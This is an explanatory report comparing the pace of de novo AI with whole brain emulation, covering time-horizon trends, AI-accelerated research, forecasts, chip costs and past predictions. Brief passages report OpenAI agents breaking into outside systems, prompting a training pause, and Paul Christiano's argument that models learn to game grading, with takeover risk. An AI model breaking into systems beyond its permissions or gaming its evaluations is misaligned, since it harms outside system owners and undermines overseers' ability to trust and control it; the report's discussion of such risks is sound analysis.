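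This growth has surprised people who follow it closely. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, as she recounts in Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The November figure of a working week, or about 40 hours, is near the top of her range, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

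The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. The 12-hour estimate had a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the tasks were long enough to challenge the model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift the date at which agents reach a given horizon by only about four months.

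A steady doubling time also need not mean steady progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons may have come from this range of similarly hard tasks, which today's models have long since passed.

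### Paid work and mathematics

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs because they come with full instructions and a program can usually score the result. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to ordinary work. They gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often judges rated the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from Anthropic, reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

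The best score rose by about 3 percentage points a month over the thirteen months, and a straight line at that rate reaches 90% around March 2028. But scores cannot pass 100%, so an S-shaped curve may be more suitable. On a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, the odds of success multiply at a steady rate. They rose 27-fold, from 0.026 to 0.70, and a score of 90% requires odds of 9, a further 13-fold rise. At the same rate, that takes about ten months, until September 2027. Two scores are too few to show which curve is right, and the projects that agents still fail may be harder in ways that slow the next gains.

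Even a 90% score would not mean that AI had replaced 90% of freelancers. A client would still have to find the bad results, and checking an architect's plan or an animated film can take an expert a long time. Freelance projects also leave out much of an ordinary job, such as knowing a company's history or noticing that a manager has asked for the wrong thing.

Mathematicians can avoid most of the checking by writing a proof in a formal language and having a computer verify every step. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. In October, Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* described how the company's agents had done the same in 24 days for the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Both projects formalized known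 results, but AI has also found new proofs, including a proof in November 2026 of the Riemann hypothesis, then one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

### How much AI research does AI do?

If AI can speed up AI research, past rates of progress will be a poor guide to future ones. By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person in the research organisation, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. But people still set priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once.

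Agents' performance also varies by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports newer OpenAI figures, from November. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, but they failed on about 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

It is difficult to tell how much this activity adds to progress. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to estimate that this increase made each researcher more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. Making one step of a project much faster speeds up the whole project by less, as with brain mapping.

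METR took a more direct approach in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

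Most of the public evidence that AI progress has sped up comes from an index that combines scores from many tests. Anthropic's scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Across all developers, the figure is 1.4. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Epoch AI notes that more frequent releases can also look like faster progress, so it tests for acceleration with the data arranged in four different ways.

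METR guesses that AI caused most of the speedup, perhaps about 80%. Outsiders cannot fully check the assessment, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The assessment is still stronger evidence than a company's own account, because METR saw the redacted material and could publish its main conclusions.

### From trends to dates

The simplest forecast extends METR's trend. Suppose the threshold is a 50% time horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. Starting from a 40-hour horizon, that requires a 50-fold increase, or about 5.6 doublings. If horizons double every 3.6 months, agents reach the threshold in mid-2028. If the doubling time returns to the earlier seven months, they reach it in early 2030. Nobody knows whether a one-year horizon would be enough for transformative AI. A ten-year horizon would take another 12 months at the faster pace.

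*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary from early 2026, used the same trend to argue for a median estimate of three years until artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks). It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by reward used a large share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

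Other forecasts include a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that improves AI. A hypothetical example illustrates the effect. Suppose some threshold is a given number of years away at the old, unassisted pace of research, and research now moves at twice that pace. In the first scenario, the pace stays there. In the second, it doubles again after every two years' worth of progress at the old pace. In the third, it rises in the same way but stops at three times the old pace, because researchers run short of something AI cannot supply, such as chips for experiments.

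| Distance at the old pace | Pace stays at 2 times | Pace keeps rising | Pace rises, then stops at 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 24 months | 13 months | 17 months |
| 8 years | 48 months | 16 months | 33 months |

If the pace of AI progress keeps rising, doubling the distance left to transformative AI adds only three months, so two forecasters could disagree widely about that distance and still give nearly the same date. The distance matters a great deal if the pace stops rising. OpenAI expects bottlenecks that could keep the pace from rising, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time, and computing power already limits how many experiments they can run.

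The newest detailed forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. At roughly that point, a company would do better with only AI researchers than with a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI.

| Method | Forecast date |
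|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in models' judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising speedup from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Feedback model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

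All the forecasters in the group now think the superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The methods agree more closely than their reliability justifies, because several rely on the same recent surge in progress. Lifland and colleagues say that METR's report on Anthropic influenced them more than any other evidence. From it they calculate that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of reaching that speedup by November below 4%. They were right to revise a model that had been so wrong, but because it needed such a large correction within three months, it may need another.

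Their dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much, which is no longer a safe assumption. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer, after its agents broke into outside systems. Its chief scientist has called on companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). But restricting one model may not slow research much. When OpenAI imposed further limits on Astra in August, other models took up about 85% of the computing that Astra lost.

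OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. This is a company's target, not a neutral forecast, and the supervision makes it a lower bar than Lifland and colleagues' superhuman researcher. All these dates are for systems that might bring about transformative AI as Karnofsky defined it, rather than for transformative AI itself, and people disagree about how long it would take to follow.

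### Will society change as fast as the models?

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. According to Forbes Australia, he argued that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. If he is right, AI could be transformative before most businesses have worked out how to use it.

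In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from November, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue instead that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system still has to retrain its staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and redesign its procedures. They still expect capabilities to improve quickly, and they call the technology transformative. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence must follow.

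They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. METR's November tests support this view. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes how Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. This is probably because developers can easily reward a model for code that runs or a proof that checks, but not for choosing a good research direction, since it may take years to learn whether the choice was good.

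Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons estimated from METR's trend with the tasks agents complete inside AI companies. At 80% success, the METR-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by about a year and a half. Naam finds that the internal horizon has been growing much more slowly, which would make the delay longer and keep increasing it. His evidence for slower growth covers only June to October, and staff may be giving agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. But his comparison is a good reason not to treat METR's horizons as the length of job an AI can take over.

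The Remote Labor Index is evidence against the simple sceptical view that AI improves only at work a program can check. People have to judge whether a freelance design is as good as a professional's, yet the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months. The projects come with a client's brief, however, so the results still fit the narrower claim that models are weakest when they have to decide what is worth doing.

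How much organisations slow AI's effects depends on which ones have to change. AI companies have adopted their own tools very quickly. At OpenAI, agents worked fewer total hours than people until June 2026 and about three times as many by mid-August. A feedback loop in AI research needs only a few such companies, so slow adoption in hospitals and law firms would barely delay it. It would also barely delay a takeover, which doesn't depend on customers adopting AI. For AI's effects on wages, medicine or economic growth, Kapoor and his co-authors have the stronger argument, because those effects require millions of people to change how they work.

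The economic figures so far fit a technology that is spreading fast from a small base. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of that revenue. Anthropic has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the combined rate would rise even if neither company sped up. Meanwhile, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in American businesses grew only 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

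### Which milestones has AI reached?

| Milestone | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Proves famous open conjectures in mathematics | Reached |
| Speeds up AI research noticeably | Probably reached, at Anthropic at least |
| Does most freelance projects as well as a professional | Not reached; the best score is 41.3% |
| Replaces the human researchers at an AI company | Not reached |
| Does the tasks behind most full-time jobs, unaided and at a human price | Not reached |
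| Raises world economic growth to 10% a year | Not reached |

AI is still well short of the fifth milestone, the version of Karnofsky's test that suits a comparison between routes. An agent that fails more than half of a set of freelance projects cannot do most jobs unaided, and many jobs also involve physical work that none of these tests covers. AI is even further from transforming economic growth. Axios reported that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, partly because of investment in AI data centres, but growth from construction spending doesn't show that AI is doing the work.

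Karnofsky also allowed for AI that transforms the world through science while most people keep their jobs. This kind of transformation looks closer. AI already produces major results in mathematics and seems to be speeding up research at one of the companies that build it. Laboratory sciences will be harder to accelerate, because cells and chemicals still take just as long to react. Anthropic sets a threshold meant to give early warning of dangerous acceleration in AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July 2026 models had plausibly crossed it, although METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

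## Is computing hardware holding back either route?

AI companies and brain modellers both use graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once, but manufacturers design the most powerful ones for AI. According to Epoch AI, buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, far more than anyone spends on simulating brains.

### What a dollar of computing buys

From 2023 to 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more computing performance each year after inflation (90% range 36% to 66%), according to Epoch AI. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. But it barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. A forecaster who fitted a trend in mid-2024 would have found growth of only 6% a year.

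Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) examined a longer record in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, measuring the memory as well as the speed of 102 GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025.

| | Doubling time | Yearly growth per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating speed (16-bit numbers) | 1.4 years | 41% |
| Memory size | 3.3 years | 9% |
| Memory bandwidth (how fast data moves in and out) | 3.4 years | 8% |

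Speed has grown much faster than memory, partly because Nvidia redesigned its chips for AI. In 2017 it added tensor cores, circuits that multiply blocks of numbers at once, which is most of what a neural network does. Tensor cores and hardware support for 16-bit numbers together raised peak speed about tenfold. A brain model benefits less from tensor cores because each neuron connects to a few thousand scattered others, so the numbers rarely form blocks.

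AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, but companies are adding chips faster than that. The highest power capacity of any single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Analysts usually measure this power in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip released in 2022. In January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, now has about 1.5 million.

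Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and a single company in Taiwan makes almost all of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Memory and packaging have been the scarcest inputs. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and a similar share of the advanced packaging that joins the two. They used only about 11% of the most advanced processor manufacturing, so they could get more of it by outbidding phone and PC makers. Epoch AI expects processor manufacturing to become a more serious bottleneck in the next few years.

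### How much computing does a brain do?

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in their 2008 roadmap that emulating a human brain would take between 10^15 and 10^30 operations (single additions or multiplications) a second. The range is so wide because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation has to include.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe how more detailed neuron models need more computing power. The least demanding common model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron used in the Berkeley fly model, tracks a single voltage. The Hodgkin–Huxley model also tracks the flow of sodium and potassium through the cell's membrane. For more detail, modellers can divide the neuron into compartments, each with its own voltage, to capture what happens in its branches. The table multiplies the typical computing power needed per neuron by the 86 billion neurons in a human brain.

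| Model of each neuron | Operations per millisecond, per neuron | Operations per second, all neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4 to 40 | 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | about 1,000 | 9 × 10^16 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 5 compartments | about 5,000 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 500 compartments | about 500,000 | 4 × 10^19 |

These figures leave out the connections between neurons, which often take more computing than the neurons. Suppose each neuron has 3,000 connections, and the program does one operation per connection every tenth of a millisecond, a typical time step. The connections alone then need 2.6 × 10^18 operations a second, about one and a half times the measured speed of El Capitan, an American supercomputer that cost roughly $600 million. A model that followed individual atoms would be out of reach, since researchers can simulate the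 atoms of a single ion channel, one of the pores in a neuron's membrane, for at most a few millionths of a second.

To estimate from such figures when emulation will arrive, a forecaster chooses a level of detail, or draws one at random as Sandberg did, and works out when some project could afford the computing. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, getting from the bottom to the top of the roadmap's range would take about 87 years.

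Forecasters who predicted that de novo AI would arrive when a brain's worth of computing became affordable assumed that a program could match a person with about that much. They left out the difficulty of finding the program. A single Nvidia B300 chip can do about 4.5 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, above the low end of the roadmap's range, but nobody has software that would let a chip do everything a person does.

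Another version of the argument counts the computing a brain does while it learns. At 10^15 operations a second, a person does about 10^24 operations in their first thirty years. Colossus 2 could do as many in about eleven minutes at peak speed. Even if the true figure for the brain were a thousand times higher, Colossus 2 would need only about eight days. Since AI still can't do most jobs unaided, either the brain does far more computing than the low estimates suggest or today's algorithms learn much less from the same amount of computing, and neither possibility implies a date for transformative AI.

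### Trading hardware for software

A company that cannot afford enough computing can wait for cheaper chips or look for a more efficient algorithm. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed about every eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects two other estimates that are close to this, six months and seven and a half months.

Suppose training a system with some new ability takes 10^27 operations with today's algorithms, and a company can afford only 10^26, a tenth of that. The table shows how long the company would wait with a fixed budget if better algorithms halve the requirement every eight months.

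| What improves | Wait |
|---|---|
| Chips only | 5.8 years |
| Algorithms only | 2.2 years |
| Both | 1.6 years |

If chips stopped getting cheaper, the company would wait only about seven months longer than if both chips and algorithms kept improving. A halt in algorithmic progress would delay it by more than four years.

Prices for using AI models show a similar pattern. According to Epoch AI, the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The performance per dollar of newly sold chips less than doubled over about the same period. Competition between AI companies explains some of the difference, but much of it must come from smaller models and better software.

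The substitution has limits, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. A long shortage of chips would therefore slow progress in software too, and the estimated delay of seven months is probably too short.

Emulation researchers can make a similar trade only if they know which biological details they can leave out. If one compartment per neuron worked as well as 500, simulating the neurons would take 500 times less computing. Finding this out requires experiments on real neurons, so better emulation software depends on the same scarce biological data as the rest of the project.

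### Running a human brain

The largest attempt so far is Fudan University's 2024 simulation of 86 billion neurons. Schons reports that it used about 14,000 GPUs and ran at 1/120 of real speed. At that efficiency, running the same model in real time would take about 1.7 million GPUs, even if the work could be divided perfectly. The model was also much cruder than a brain, with guessed wiring and too few connections.

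Schons estimates that simulating a brain with the simplest possible neurons would take about 20 GPUs for a mouse and 20,000 for a human. He warns that the human simulation would still run slowly, because the GPUs would spend most of their time moving data. The gap between 20,000 and 1.7 million roughly indicates how much speed the Fudan team lost to data transfer, older hardware and inefficient software.

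Zanichelli and colleagues made their own estimates of the hardware needed to simulate brains, using models that ranged from the simplest neurons to Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with five compartments. They estimated that a single modern GPU could simulate the brain of a worm or a fly, and a small cluster could simulate a mouse's. A human brain would need a large cluster, at most about the size of xAI's original Colossus, which had 100,000 H100s. The estimates leave out long-term changes in the connections between neurons, so the simulated brains would not form lasting memories.

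Computing speed has grown faster than the speed of moving data, a gap engineers call the memory wall. Every two years over the past few decades, peak computing speed has roughly tripled, while the rate at which chips can read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the rate at which they can exchange data 1.4-fold. The supercomputer El Capitan calculates about 42,400 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory.

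A conventional brain simulation updates every neuron and connection at every time step. Most of these updates are wasted, since a typical neuron fires only a few times a second. An event-driven simulation updates a connection only when a signal arrives, which can cut the computation by a couple of orders of magnitude. But it still has to store the state of every connection, including idle ones, so memory size may then determine how many GPUs an emulation needs.

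Data transfer also limits how fast an emulation can think. At normal speed, thousands of GPUs have to finish each step and exchange signals within 100 microseconds. At a hundred times normal speed, they would have one microsecond, which is about how long a message takes to pass between two machines in a data centre. Emulations that fast, which would experience a year in a few days, would need a different kind of computer.

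### What an hour of emulation would cost

Hardware no longer rules out a demonstration of brain emulation. At the 2025 price of about $26,000 for an H100, 20,000 of them would cost $520 million, within the budget of up to $1 billion that Sandberg assumed. Several AI companies already own that many. If they had a complete and accurate model of a human brain, built from simple simulated neurons, they could probably run it this year, at least slowly.

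Running the emulation as a worker would cost about $40,000 an hour, based on 20,000 high-end GPUs rented at around $2 an hour each. Allowing for half or twice as many GPUs gives a range of $20,000 to $80,000. These figures assume that the emulation runs at normal speed. At the Fudan simulation's efficiency, an hour of simulated life would cost about $3.4 million.

An emulation would cost 800 times as much as a person hired for $50 an hour, and employers will not pay that. Emulations would therefore fail the price test for transformative AI by a wide margin, however faithfully they reproduced human thought. The 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026 could run only about 750 emulations, even if they did nothing else. At those chips' average power use, each emulation would draw about 13 megawatts, compared with about 20 watts for a living brain.

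These figures are for 2026, and even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s. The price in 2048 depends on which hardware trend it follows. If it falls as fast as computing performance per dollar rises, at 49% a year, $40,000 an hour becomes about $6, and emulations could transform the economy almost as soon as they worked. If it falls only as fast as memory per dollar rises, at 9% a year, it becomes about $6,000, and emulations would remain scientific instruments for decades.

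The slower trend fits the memory problem better, but it is probably too pessimistic. Del Sozzo and colleagues divided each GPU's memory by the GPU's full price, most of which pays for other things. A manufacturer with enough customers could build an emulation chip with more memory and less computing power. AI companies also struggle to move data when they run their models, and are spending heavily to solve this. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

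Some of that improvement wouldn't carry over to emulation. When a company serves a language model to many users, a GPU can read part of the model from memory once and use it for all of them. Emulations of different people couldn't share these reads because their connections differ. Copies of one person could share them at first, but less and less as each copy learned different things.

A few extraordinary people might still be worth emulating at such prices. Running one emulation continuously at $40,000 an hour costs about $350 million a year, and a government might pay that for an extra copy of a brilliant weapons designer or virologist. But the copy would think no faster than the original, and the same money could hire a thousand very good scientists. Emulation therefore has little chance of being transformative until its price falls at least a hundredfold, unless a brain can be emulated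 with far less computing than these models use.

### Have new kinds of hardware mattered?

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, listed ways computing might keep improving, at a time when many forecasters expected Moore's law to end soon. These included quantum computers, optical computers, carbon nanotube transistors, and neuromorphic chips, which imitate how neurons signal. He also pointed out that much cheaper computing could affect which kinds of AI arrive first, by favouring those that need the most computing.

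Most of the progress since then has come from specialising chips for AI, a less exotic item on his list. Manufacturers have also joined several pieces of silicon into one large processor and stacked memory chips on top of each other. These methods make each chip more expensive. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, but has about 200 times the performance.

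Neuromorphic chips are the strongest candidate for hardware that would enable emulation, because they are event-driven by design. IBM's TrueNorth chip had a million artificial neurons in 2014, and Intel's Hala Point system, at Sandia National Laboratories, has 1.15 billion. About 75 Hala Points would have enough neurons for a human brain. But Hala Point has only about 110 connections per neuron, so giving each neuron 3,000 connections would take about 2,000 systems. Zanichelli and colleagues add that Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are hard to run on event-driven hardware because their voltages change continuously, and that event-driven computing saves less in dense networks that fire often. Some GPU software now also supports event-driven simulation. Neuromorphic chips could make emulation cheaper, particularly by using less energy, but the main simulations of large brains do not depend on them.

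Neither route depends on quantum computers. The standard equations for neurons and neural networks are ordinary arithmetic on very large amounts of data, which quantum computers are poorly suited to loading and storing. Quantum computers would matter for emulation if thought relied on quantum effects in the brain, but there is little evidence that it does.

Eth expected nanotechnology to provide a replacement for silicon. So far engineers have kept improving silicon, and carbon nanotube transistors have not reached AI data centres. If emulation comes to depend on nanotechnology, it will more likely be for Eth's neural probes than for computers.

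AI now depends on a steady supply of advanced chips and fast memory from a few factories. A war or an earthquake in Taiwan would slow AI companies within months, but it would hardly affect brain mappers at first, because they are waiting for data.

### Which route gains more from cheaper chips?

Extra computing power currently helps de novo AI more than brain modelling. AI developers can use it immediately for training, experiments and serving customers, while brain modellers still don't have enough data to model even a worm.

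Cheaper chips are only part of the reason AI developers have so much computing power. The amount they use to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Chips are improving by 49% a year, so the remaining 3.4-fold growth has to come from buying more of them and training for longer. That spending cannot keep growing so fast. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. If investors become less willing to cover the difference, AI developers will rely more on cheaper chips and better algorithms.

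Once researchers had a working emulation, its main obstacle would be price, which would depend mostly on memory. Falling hardware costs would then matter more to emulation than to AI, because AI developers can also train smaller models that do the same work.

A long stall in hardware would therefore delay both routes, but at different stages. De novo AI would arrive somewhat later, though the delay would be shorter than the chip trend alone suggests, because algorithms would keep improving for a while. The first human emulation might still arrive on the same date, since it is limited by progress in biology, but it could then stay too expensive to compete with people for several more decades. Slow hardware progress therefore hurts emulation more if the winner is the first route to do most jobs for what people charge, but helps it a little if the winner is the first to give a working demonstration,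 because AI is held back while brain mapping catches up.

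## How have earlier forecasts of the order fared?

No route has yet produced AI that does most jobs for what a human would cost, so we can't yet tell which forecasts of the final order were right. We can score only intermediate claims, such as which methods would drive progress, what a project would deliver by a certain year, and which abilities AI would gain first. On these claims, forecasters between about 2005 and 2016 often overrated brain science and underrated machine learning, though some of the people who knew AI best did not.

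### Polls that ranked the routes

Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) reported the most direct poll on the question in *Machine Intelligence Survey*. At a conference that January, they asked how similar the first human-level machine intelligence would be to the human brain. Of the 32 people who answered, 8 chose whole brain emulation, 12 chose something substantially inspired by biology, and 12 chose something completely artificial, as different from a brain as a plane is from a bird. The poll had no clear favourite, since a split at least this uneven would occur about 60% of the time if all three answers were equally popular among such people. The quarter who chose emulation also can't be read as a 25% probability, because each person could circle only one answer, and someone who gave emulation a 30% chance would probably have circled another.

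Today's leading systems are neural networks, which could count as either completely artificial or inspired by biology. Which group of twelve looks right so far depends on that classification. Only the eight who chose emulation look wrong either way.

The same people were unsure about AI even in the short term. A month before IBM's Watson computer played two human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, their median estimate of its chance of winning was 64.5%. Watson won. A single win can't show that the estimate was too low, but people who followed AI closely did not know what a nearly finished system could do.

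Müller and Bostrom asked a larger sample a related question in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 replied. They asked which research approaches might contribute the most to a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and respondents could choose as many as they liked. The table gives some of the answers.

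| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 48% |
| Cognitive architectures (designs that join modules for memory, planning and so on) | 42% |
| Algorithms that neuroscientists find in the brain | 42% |
| Neural networks | 40% |
| Faster hardware | 37% |
| Large datasets | 36% |
| A method that nobody knows yet | 33% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29% |

Today's language models are built almost entirely from neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets, and more than a third of respondents chose each of these. But cognitive science and neuroscience were each chosen more often, and neither has contributed much to recent progress.

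The groups gave similar answers except about emulation. Among attendees of two Oxford conferences on general AI, 46% chose it, while none of the most cited AI researchers did. Only 29 of those researchers replied, so the true share among their peers could have been as high as about 10%, but chance does not explain a gap this large. The attendees were self-selected, and Bostrom's institute, which had published the emulation roadmap, hosted the conferences. Open Philanthropy reviewed the surveys available in 2016 and found that all except the survey of the most cited researchers had asked mostly people outside AI, or enthusiasts for human-level AI, or people chosen by no objective standard.

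The most cited researchers therefore deserve credit for their scepticism about emulation. Their median year for even odds of such a machine was 2050, while the conference-goers' was 2040. If current forecasts for de novo AI are even roughly right, the conference-goers were closer on the date, although they overrated emulation. Müller and Bostrom also found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave, so someone who changed their mind about the route would apparently have had little reason to change the date.

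Later in 2011, after its annual summit, the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, held a workshop where participants compared the two brain-based routes. The workshop's report forecast that neuromorphic AI would come before emulation. In *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion of the report, one reader objected that a neuron is only a component, like a transistor, and that an engineer who can simulate neurons still has to work out how to build a mind from them. Another replied that evolution has already shaped neurons to produce intelligence, and that brains are working examples of how to connect them. Engineers could also simulate the simpler parts of a brain before the whole.

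In his 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom similarly predicted that emulation research would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude, distorted human mind. So far, ideas and tools have mostly gone the other way, from AI to brain mapping. That counts only slightly against this prediction, because it was about what would happen as emulation got close, and emulation is not close yet.

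### Forecasts that put emulation first

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy in which emulated people do almost all the work. Eth points out that the analysis assumes emulation arrives long before de novo AI otherwise would have. After the first emulation, the price of emulations has to fall below human wages for most jobs and the economy has to settle into a new pattern, while nobody manages to build another kind of human-level AI, even with emulations working on it. Emulation's early arrival is a premise of the book, so Hanson's account of what would follow could be sound even if emulation comes last, though he also had a reason for thinking the premise plausible.

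Hanson had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had moved towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. A typical answer was 5% to 10% of the way. At a constant pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, which leaves plenty of time for emulation. Open Philanthropy objected to the sample, which was made up of people he "happened to ask about AI progress". A better sample might not have helped much, because there is no unit for measuring progress towards human-level ability, and researchers had to guess both how far their subfield had come and how far it had left to go. Ten years after the book came out, AI agents complete about 40% of a set of paid freelance projects to a professional standard, and nobody has a complete working emulation of a worm.

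Other early forecasters used brain emulation to set a latest date for AI. According to Foresight Institute's *More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit*, the speakers divided roughly into those who expected to design AI and those who discussed emulating the brain. The second group included Sandberg, the philosopher David Chalmers and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil argued that brain science and computing were both advancing so fast that by some foreseeable date people would understand how the brain works and have the computing power to emulate it. Sandberg said in a 2009 talk that emulation "puts a time limit on ai", since AI researchers who had not succeeded by the time emulation arrived would be too late to be first.

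If *T* is any year, this argument amounts to

P(human-level AI of any kind by *T*) ≥ P(human emulation by *T*).

The inequality is correct, and nothing since has contradicted it. But it holds whether de novo AI comes fifty years before emulation or one day after, so it does not establish the order in which the routes will arrive.

Contributors to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion from 2014, debated whether emulation or AI would come first. One argued that emulation only required carrying out a list of known tasks, whereas nobody knew what designing a general AI would involve. A clever insight might bring AI much sooner, but no insight would quickly produce the microscopes or supercomputers that emulation needed. Another contributor accepted that AI might therefore arrive quickly, but still expected it to take longer than emulation on average.

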